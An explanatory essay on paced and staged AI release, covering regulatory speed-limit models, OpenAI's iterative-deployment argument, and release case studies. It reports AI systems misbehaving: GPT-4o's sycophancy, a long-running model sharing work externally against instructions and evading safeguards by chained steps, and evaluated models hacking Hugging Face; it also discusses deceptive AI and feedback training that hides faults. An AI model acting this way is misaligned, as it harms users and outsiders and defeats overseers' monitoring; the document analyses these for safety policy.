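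### When the firm knows more than the regulator

A developer usually knows more about its system than a regulator does, and the regulator may not even know what the developer can find out. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case result across everything the developer might learn. They find that the regulator can charge a fixed fee at the start, add no further charge as development proceeds, and set a hard quota.

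Below the quota, no tax or subsidy distorts the firm's response to what it learns. The firm always wants at least as much development as the regulator would want with the same information, so if the firm chooses to stop, the regulator would want to stop too.

The quota protects society from "weak optimism", where the firm is just hopeful enough to continue but the regulator, knowing the same facts, would stop. This can happen when harms are rare and extreme, because each stretch without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a quota, society's losses can then grow without limit. A tax that rises steeply enough can give similar protection.

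If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota as its own beliefs change. The firm's stated confidence is not enough reason to adjust it, because the regulator cannot tell whether the firm is strongly or weakly optimistic.

### Adaptive speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning from both waiting and use. At each date a firm chooses the scale of a technology, which it can raise but never lower. People learn more as the scale grows and as time passes. Scale and time can also interact, since some side effects may appear only after prolonged wide use.

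The technology is either good or bad. If it is good, society gains more as its scale grows, and if it is bad, society loses more. The firm's payoff, u, depends on society's payoff, v:

u = g(v)

The function g always rises with v, at an increasing rate. The firm therefore takes an outsized share of large gains or a reduced share of large losses, and accepts risks that society would refuse. The regulator knows no more than the firm, and possibly much less, and doesn't know the exact form of g.

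To set the limit, the regulator asks what scale it would choose at each date if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. It solves:

maximise E[Σ β^(t−1) V(μₜ, ℓₜ)], with ℓₜ never falling

V is society's expected payoff at date t, given the scale ℓₜ and the belief μₜ that the technology is good, and β is the discount factor. The solution is a maximum scale for each date, which depends on what the regulator has learned by then. The firm may choose any scale up to that maximum without charge, but may not exceed it. Setting a maximum for each date limits how fast the technology can grow.

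In the example from the start of this section, suppose waiting has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the truth by period two, a release at a tenth of full scale has a 90 per cent chance, and a full release is certain to reveal it. If a release cannot be withdrawn, waiting is worth 4, the release at a tenth of full scale is worth 7.08, and the full release is worth 6. The regulator should therefore cap the release at a tenth in period one. In period two it should lift the cap if the system has proved harmless, and otherwise leave it in place.

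Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns and whichever g describes its preferences. Their proof starts with a firm that knows exactly what the regulator knows. With such a firm, no rule can do better for society than the regulator could by running the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that.

They then show that the speed limit never delivers less. A firm that always grows to the limit produces the result the regulator would have chosen. A firm that stays below the limit must have a reason, such as private bad news or the hope of learning more before it commits. Because the firm tolerates more risk than society does, a slowdown that benefits the firm also benefits society. If k is the slope of g just above zero, then:

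society's expected gain from going slower ≥ (1/k) × the firm's expected gain from going slower

The hardest step is accounting for the future, because staying small today also changes what the firm can do later. Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the last date to show that the same inequality holds when those later options are included.

### A limit the regulator would keep

A regulator may announce a rule and later regret it. A firm that expects this may grow faster, or hold back, to influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would do at least as well in every case it considers possible and better in at least one. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust rule that is time-consistent.

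The proof shows that any robust rule must impose the same maximum scale and must not make reaching it more expensive than stopping short. The only alternatives left are rules that reward growth below that limit.

A regulator might cap the invoice agent at 1,000 customers for now and pay the firm a bonus for reaching that number. If the firm privately notices at 400 customers that forgers are adapting, it will keep growing for the bonus, though it would otherwise prefer to stop. The regulator could do better by paying the same sum wherever the firm stopped, because the firm would then act on what it had learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this change "ironing". A regulator would always want to iron out a reward for growth, so it could not credibly promise to keep one. Removing these rewards date by date, starting from the end, leaves only the speed limit.

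The regulator in the model wants what society wants, and keeping the limit remains in society's interest as the regulator learns more. The regulator therefore needs no special power to bind itself. The same is not true of a developer that sets its own limit, because the developer has a firm's tolerance for risk and would be tempted to raise the limit whenever the limit began to constrain it.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

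The model has one regulator, which can make exceeding the limit prohibitively expensive. Real companies have other choices. In the regulatory game Lancieri describes in *AI regulation*, a company may comply, evade the rules or leave the jurisdiction. According to the paper, companies can also share their profits with places that offer lax rules, and governments may favour their own firms in disputes with other countries. If the invoice firm could serve the same bakeries from abroad, the cap would mainly affect where the firm was based.

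The model assumes that scale can never fall. This fits published model weights fairly well but a hosted service less well, because the developer can switch the service off. In the two-period example, an immediate full release is worth 18 − 12η, where η is the chance that withdrawal fails. This exceeds the 8 from waiting as long as η is below 83 per cent. A limit designed for irreversible systems could therefore restrict a reversible one too much. But this high threshold depends on the assumption that no harm occurs in period one, and η may rise as customers dismiss their bookkeepers.

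The guarantee covers many kinds of firm, but only if g always rises, meaning that whatever hurts society also hurts the firm at least a little. Suppose the invoice firm earns a fee on every payment, including forged ones, and its contract leaves every loss with the customer. The firm would then have no reason to slow down after bad news, and it might grow to the limit while knowing that the agent was harmful. Making the firm refund part of each loss would bring it back within the model's assumptions.

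The regulator must also know society's payoffs and start with a probability that the technology is good. The guarantee protects the regulator if it is ignorant about the firm, but not if it gets either of these wrong. If the shop owners and their banks disagree about how bad a forged payment is, they will calculate different speed limits, and the theorem does not determine which to use.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from continued scaling without significant harm. They also extend the model to cases where waiting gives people time to reduce the danger as well as understand it, and find that the speed limit is still the best robust rule.

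### Competition

In the example, waiting is worth 8 only if the market is still available in period two. If the chance that a rival takes it first is more than 25 per cent, waiting is worth less than an immediate irreversible release, which is worth 6.

Two similar firms can push each other into releasing. Suppose the truth emerges with time, and a firm that releases alone takes 4 from the expected earnings of a rival that waits. One firm's expected results are:

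| | The rival waits | The rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| The firm waits | 8 | 4 |
| The firm releases | 10 | 6 |

Each firm earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and get 6, although both would have got 8 by waiting. These figures assume that each firm bears all the harm its system does. A firm that bore only a third of that harm would value an immediate release at 14 and would not wait even without a rival.

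Competition can also resemble a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag is best for everyone, and no hunter gains by leaving as long as the others stay. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) compares the rivalry between countries over AI to this game. The two firms would be in a stag hunt if the one that released early gained only 1 of the 4 that its rival lost, perhaps because customers put off by the rush bought from neither. Releasing alone would then be worth 7, less than the 8 from waiting together. Each firm would still release if it expected the other to, since it would get 6 by releasing and 4 by waiting.

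A rival's release can also make waiting more valuable. If firms can learn about a system only through its use, a firm that waits alone learns nothing, and waiting is worth 0. If a rival releases a similar system and takes no customers from the waiting firm, that firm learns from the rival's experience, and waiting is worth 8. Each firm would then rather let the other release first, so both may wait.

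## The argument for iterative deployment

If people can learn about a system only by using it, some developer has to release it first. OpenAI has argued since at least 2023 that developers should release systems early and repeatedly, starting with weak ones. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans), called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". OpenAI noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, and hoped that releasing less powerful versions first would leave fewer situations in which developers get only one chance.

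OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) ties iterative deployment to a view of how AI progresses. If AGI arrived in a sudden leap, developers could prepare only by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says it reasoned this way when it initially withheld its GPT-2 language model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

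OpenAI does not set the argument out step by step, but it needs six premises:

- Use reveals things about a system that tests miss.
- The harms that appear early are small.
- The developer can see them.
- The developer can reverse them.
- The developer acts on what it sees.
- The next system resembles the last closely enough for the lessons to apply.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi considered the 2025 statement strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. The evidence for the six premises is uneven and is best for the first.

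### What ChatGPT taught its makers about the market

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and called it the latest step in its iterative deployment. The company listed known faults, such as plausible but wrong answers, and asked users to report others. It also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

Few people at OpenAI expected much from the ChatGPT preview. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes that nobody there had thought the chatbot was really useful, according to a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025). That autumn OpenAI had decided to shelve it and work on products for particular fields, but changed course after those failed to catch on inside the company. Some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account in Willison (2023),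 but a million people signed up in five days.

OpenAI also misjudged how people would use ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had expected "a strictly utilitarian product" and was surprised that people used it for fun, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Nick Turley*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. The study found that the share of use unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2025 (Thoughtful Technologist, *How People Use ChatGPT*). Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that this was "more wholesome and practical than I expected".

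OpenAI probably could not have learned all this from surveys, since its own staff were wrong by a factor of ten about the first week. But most of the lessons did not require an unlimited release. A few thousand invited users could have shown that people enjoy talking to a chatbot. Only measuring the size of the demand required opening sign-ups to the public, and OpenAI could have done that with a cap on users, raising it as the waiting list grew.

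The lessons also went out of date as people's uses of the systems changed, and the risks with them. By May 2025 many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI said it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Counting conversations by subject is of little use in judging whether such advice helps people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for the kind of replies that users mark with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal,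 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launch. The last was an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version so the company could compare their reactions with those of other users.

| Test | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | Enough breadth and depth to catch sycophancy |
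| Safety tests | Nothing that blocked the launch | Most harms that do not involve a malicious user |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy as a named thing to look for |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the update | Any detailed measure of sycophancy |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of its testers' impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

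The New York Times gave a harsher account after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees (Slashdot, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*). The winner of the A/B test, known internally as HH, stood out from many candidate versions partly because users were more likely to return to it daily (Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the investigation). The team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers put the engagement figures first (The Decoder, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*). OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both the company had a warning and gave more weight to a measure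 of popularity.

OpenAI released and withdrew the update in roughly five days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

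This is good evidence that a developer can reverse a change to a service it hosts, but weaker evidence that the developer can see the harm. The Decoder notes that the version OpenAI restored, from March, had problems with sycophancy too. Another reprint, The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reports that company leaders had been receiving puzzling emails since that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Through the feedback loop, OpenAI caught a sudden jump in flattery that became obvious over a weekend, but it was much slower to catch the milder flattery that was already there. Restoring the old model also could not undo anything that people had done on the new one's advice.

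Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch", so it promised to announce even subtle updates and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates.

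These substantial changes support the premise that the developer acts on what it learns. But the A/B test was already a small, reversible stage of release, as the argument recommends. It failed to catch the sycophancy because people like being flattered, so the flattery improved the model's score. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time. With a slower rollout judged by the same measure, the sycophantic model could still have reached everyone.

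The speed of noticing matters as much as the speed of withdrawal. For a harm that occurs at a steady rate:

total harm = harm per day × (days to notice + days to withdraw)

Suppose forgers discover a trick that sends them one in every 1,000 of the invoice agent's payments. At the planned 2.4 million payments a year, with an average loss of $1,500, they will take nearly $10,000 a day. If the firm notices and withdraws the agent within five days, as OpenAI did, the trick costs just under $50,000. If nobody notices until unpaid suppliers complain a month later, it costs about $300,000. In a first stage with 50 businesses, the same month would cost only $3,000, but that is just two forged payments, which might be too few for the firm to recognise a pattern.

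### Harm that starts before release

In 2023 OpenAI wanted society to work out what it wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". The reasoning is that harm begins with release, and that releasing a weak system early keeps the harm small. In July 2026 OpenAI published a case that fits this reasoning fairly well and, a day later, disclosed another that does not fit it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first case. The company had given a few of its staff access to a model that could work unaided for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that none of the existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that could interrupt its work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards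 caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious evasion of the safeguards.

Even in this well-run stage, the model did something that OpenAI could not undo. It posted its solution to a public competition on an outside website, despite instructions to share it only within the company. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Nobody was hurt, since the posting only helped people train a small language model in fewer steps. A posting that contained a password or a dangerous method would have been just as hard to recall.

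On 21 July OpenAI announced that models it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. It called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models had been trying to complete a test of their hacking skills. They also reached customer accounts at two other services, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a system that had not reached any public stage of release harmed outsiders.

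OpenAI also had warnings that made the harm at least roughly foreseeable. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, an internal team had seen models going online without permission. OpenAI did not act on these warnings in time, and it later acknowledged that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

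Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing before release. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside firms testing its models had also seen activity spread beyond the intended boundaries.

Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that a release policy is not to blame for an accident in testing. A developer that never released anything would still have to test its models, and might have had the same accident. OpenAI eventually responded by pausing some training while it strengthened its safeguards, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

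The reply is fair, but it changes what the argument recommends. A small public release does not keep early harm small if the model can already affect outsiders from inside the laboratory. The first stage begins when a capable model first runs with access to tools or a network, and it needs its own limits and gate.

### Whether the next system resembles the last

The most far-reaching objection concerns the sixth premise and predates ChatGPT. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) accepts that people are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that humanity probably survives if that method works for AI, so the cases in which AI kills everyone are mostly those in which the method fails. He concludes that researchers who want to reduce that risk should concentrate on those cases.

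This is an argument about where the danger lies, and it can hold even if iteration usually works. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that iteration works, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it fails, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. The total risk is:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

About 85 per cent of that risk comes from the unlikely case. A developer's long record of finding and fixing faults would therefore provide little information about most of the danger.

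Wentworth names two well-known ways for iteration to fail. AI abilities might jump so suddenly that developers must get the first dangerous system right on the first attempt, or a system might behave well to deceive the people watching it. He thinks other failures are more robust, and these do not require an especially clever machine.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its replies, similarly removes the faults that people notice and favours the ones they overlook. The GPT-4o update was a mild case. Both the training and the A/B test rewarded approval, but the fault was never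 completely hidden, because expert testers sensed it and the public soon complained.

A developer may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets a design that works perfectly in every trial, and publishes it without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. He also gives a real example, leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people in ways that took decades of wide use to appear.

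Some goals are hard to measure. Wentworth quotes another researcher, Paul Christiano, on the difference between persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping Bob work out whether he should. An AI can learn to persuade by trial and error because anyone can count votes, but it can't learn to help Bob decide in the same way because nobody has a quick measure of whether he decided well.

Readers of the essay replied that iteration can work partially. Training on feedback removes some faults and hides others, but the benefits may still outweigh the harm. People can also make hidden problems easier to study, for example by building tools that examine a model's internal activity. And a company that hides its faults tends to lose customers or end up in court, so society can correct mistakes that the company won't. This last reply works for bakeries and software firms because the rest of society survives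 their failures, but it is less reassuring about a failure large enough to damage the courts and the customers too.

A more modest reply is that developers may have to get the first truly dangerous system right on the first attempt, but could still learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand. The disagreement is then about whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and work carefully towards one that fully accepts human correction. Even its author thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

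OpenAI's experience offers evidence both for and against iterative deployment. In 2025 the company cautioned that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and this proved true of its long-running model of 2026. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a barrier, and OpenAI's safeguards checked one action at a time. The new model kept trying, sometimes through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, so OpenAI had to start monitoring whole sequences of actions. Years of experience with earlier models had not prepared the company for this. It still found the problem during limited use, because the new failures were numerous enough to notice and not yet severe.

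### When the argument goes through

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the 2025 statement tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection matters most under deep uncertainty, when nobody can show whether the six premises hold, because the decision can then depend on who has the burden of proof. If critics must prove that a premise fails, the developer may release a model because the evidence to settle the question is missing, but if the developer must prove that all six hold, it may never release anything.

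A reasonable rule is to base the burden of proof for each stage on the worst mistake that stage allows. If a stage can cause only small losses, and the people who bear them have agreed to take part, a developer can release the system to find out what happens. If one undetected failure could do severe or permanent damage, the developer should first have positive evidence that it would detect the failure in time and could stop it.

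The developer controls several of the conditions. It can limit what a model can reach, both during testing and after release. It can measure suspected harm separately from the product's popularity, and keep the previous version ready to restore. It can also give someone outside the launch team the authority to stop a release over a warning that is still vague.

The developer has much less control over whether harms appear quickly and whether the next system will fail in the same ways as the last. If it has reason to doubt either, wider release is a poor way to learn. OpenAI has accepted that its policy has limits. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted, though it did not say at what point. In 2025 it listed some alternatives for models whose risks become unacceptable: testing them in secure settings,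 limiting them to trusted users, or releasing the tools that an AI has developed but not the AI itself.

If the invoice firm wants to learn whether owners stop checking payments, it can meet the conditions by keeping caps low. If it then replaces the agent with one that searches for ways around a refused payment, the new agent should start again with fake bills and a few dozen businesses, however well the old one behaved.

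## How to order the stages of a release

Once the new invoice agent has passed its tests with fake bills and is working for a few dozen businesses, the firm has to decide which limit to relax next. It could admit more customers, raise the cap on payments or let the agent pay without the owner's approval. These steps differ in how much the firm would learn from them, how much harm they could do and how easily the firm could reverse them.

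### Five ways to widen a release

| Dimension | From narrow to wide | How the firm could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | From invited businesses to anyone who signs up | Close accounts, though some customers may depend on the agent by then |
| Volume | From ten bills a month to no limit | Lower the limit |
| Capabilities switched on | From reading bills to negotiating with suppliers | Switch the capability off |
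| Actions allowed without approval | From none to any payment | Restore approval, if owners still know how to check a bill |
| Whether weights are public | From a service the firm runs to copies that anyone can run | It can't, once someone has downloaded a copy |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists staged access among the safety measures a developer can use. Its examples include limiting access to vetted users, expanding it gradually based on monitoring results, and initially withholding the model's weights.

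Changes along several dimensions can multiply each other. If the agent may pay ten bills a month without approval, each for up to $200, the most that 50 businesses can lose this way in a month is:

50 × 10 × $200 = $100,000

Doubling any one of the three figures doubles the total, but doubling all three multiplies it by eight, to $800,000. A firm that makes several modest changes at once can take a much larger step than it intended.

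The dimensions also guard against different dangers. Admitting only trusted businesses makes it harder for criminals to study the agent. It doesn't help if the agent exceeds its instructions while working for an honest baker, but limits on what the agent may do guard against that.

### What to widen first

A sensible rule is to widen first what the developer can withdraw. Among the reversible steps, it should start with the one that teaches most for the exposure it adds:

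learning per unit of exposure = value of the answer / expected harm before withdrawal

Suppose the invoice firm has finished a stage in which 50 businesses approved every payment. Letting those businesses delegate small payments would provide information worth $200,000, at an expected harm of $1,000. Admitting 450 more businesses would provide information worth $300,000, at an expected harm of $3,000. Delegation would provide $200 of information per dollar of expected harm, compared with $100 for admitting more businesses, so the firm should try delegation first, even though the information it provides is worth less in total.

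The ratio can mislead, because a dangerous step may score well if the firm would learn a lot from it. The firm should therefore first discard any step whose worst outcome it would not accept, no matter how much it would learn, and then compare the rest. Publishing the weights usually comes last, if at all, because nobody can undo it.

If the firm needs to know what caused a change, it should expand one dimension of the release at a time. Suppose it admits 450 businesses and stops requiring owners' approval in the same month, and losses per customer triple. The larger service may have attracted more forgers, or owners may have been catching most of the forgeries when their approval was required. The firm would not know whether to stop admitting customers or to restore approval.

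Random assignment can sometimes separate causes faster. The firm could change the payment cap and the approval screen together by randomly splitting its customers into four groups, one for each combination. It would also learn whether the two changes do more harm together than apart, which testing each alone could miss. It could not isolate the effect of the total number of customers this way, because all four groups would face whatever forgers the whole service attracted.

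### Four stages for the invoice agent

Applied to the invoice agent, with invented figures, the rule gives a plan like this:

| Stage | Businesses | Payments without approval | What the firm learns | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | None | Whether the agent spots fake bills sent with the owners' consent | The agent alone stops 95 in 100 |
| 2 | The same 50 | Ten a month to known suppliers, up to $200 each | Whether owners delegate and still read the agent's reports | Half delegate, and most of those notice a planted error |
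| 3 | 500 | The same | Whether a larger service attracts more forgers | Forgery attempts per 1,000 bills do not rise for three months |
| 4 | The same 500 | The same number and size, to any supplier | Whether the agent can judge suppliers it has never paid | Losses per business stay within the agreed limit |

Each gate changes one thing. The cap on money leaving customers' accounts without approval rises from zero to $100,000 a month in stage 2 and $1 million a month in stage 3, then stays there. After stage 4, the firm could open sign-ups to everyone and keep the caps.

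Stage 3 needs more customers because criminals might ignore a service with only 50. The firm could keep owners in the habit of checking by asking them to approve one in ten small bills, chosen at random.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI built four versions of its GPT-2 language model and released them in order of size, starting with the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February 2019, followed by those with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

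During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI studied misuse with four research institutions. In August, it reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. By the last stage, researchers at Cornell University had found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI said the small gain over the 774-million version, which it had already published, made it more inclined to release the full model.

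That comparison has the weakness that Wallace and colleagues later warned about, since several small steps can add up to a large one.

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. If one article in 100 were synthetic and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human-written articles, people would have written about five of every six articles it flagged.

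The company's staff also watched online forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing it, but no evidence that anyone was writing the necessary code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out misuse by governments and sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish his version after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. The chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model.

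Larger language models were publicly available by the time OpenAI reached its final stage, so the last few months of delay probably did little to keep the capability from anyone. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". The delay also gave researchers more time to study detection. OpenAI concluded that staged release combined with sharing models with partners would be a foundation of responsible publication.

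The ordering rule supports OpenAI's decision to begin with the smallest model, because the company could not withdraw a model after releasing it. OpenAI was less clear about its gates. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might change its plans, but it didn't say how serious either would have to be.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Each of GPT-2's four stages was a different model. In 2026, developers more often kept one model on their own servers and gave more people access in steps. Three releases and one government order show how much the choice of first users and the conditions for admitting more varied.

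| | First to get access | Question for the restricted stage | What came before wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software | What defenders could find and repair | More work with partners, then safeguards for a public version |
| Executive order, June | The government, then trusted partners | How capable a model is in cybersecurity | Up to 30 days of government access |
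| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | About 20 customers approved by the government | Whether safeguards block misuse but not ordinary work | A government evaluation |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Selected organisations, with a small test group for advanced cybersecurity work | How to reduce false alarms from the safeguards | OpenAI's own tests before launch |

#### Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. The company expected other developers' models to reach this level before long and wanted defenders to repair their systems first. It promised to report publicly on what it learned within 90 days.

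The partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*).

Anthropic made better safeguards the condition for public release. It planned to introduce them first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model, so it could improve them before relying on them for a model like Mythos. This applied the ordering rule well, because ordinary users could reveal weaknesses in the safeguards without gaining access to the most dangerous skills.

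In June, less than three months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A more permissive model, Mythos 5, went only to vetted partners. This let many people use the model's general abilities while limiting its riskiest ones to a few. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model.

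#### The executive order

President Trump signed an order on frontier models on 2 June. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, it called for a classified test of models' cybersecurity skills, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, but the White House worried about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

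Participation was voluntary, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. This kind of limit sets the date of the gate but not the criterion for passing it.

Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and the company took both offline. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, was still unavailable that day. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert, had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed, according to ABC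 News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

The same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers at the government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether its safeguards would stop misuse and still let legitimate users work efficiently. It also said this kind of government control of access should not become "the long-term default".

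The approved customers could help answer the second question by reporting blocked work. The government had chosen them because it did not expect them to misuse the model, so they could help much less with the first. OpenAI also used automated attacks and outside experts to look for misuse.

The public gained access in July, after the government's evaluation. It was unclear whether OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had learned anything during the restricted stage that changed the release.

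#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. The company considered the dangers of malicious users and of unauthorised actions by the model itself.

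Restricting access mainly addresses the first danger. Access for advanced cybersecurity work would begin with a small group of testers, then extend to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI addressed the second danger by training the model to respect restrictions and adding monitors that could stop its work. In a simulated test designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted them in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

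The ordinary version became available much faster. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that it went to organisations in the Daybreak Access programme on 3 September, with paying customers to follow within days. Business customers and those on the more expensive Pro plans began to get it a day later, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026). A day is long enough to notice an obvious fault, but not to learn how determined attackers will adapt, so for the wider release OpenAI was relying mostly on its earlier tests and on monitoring.

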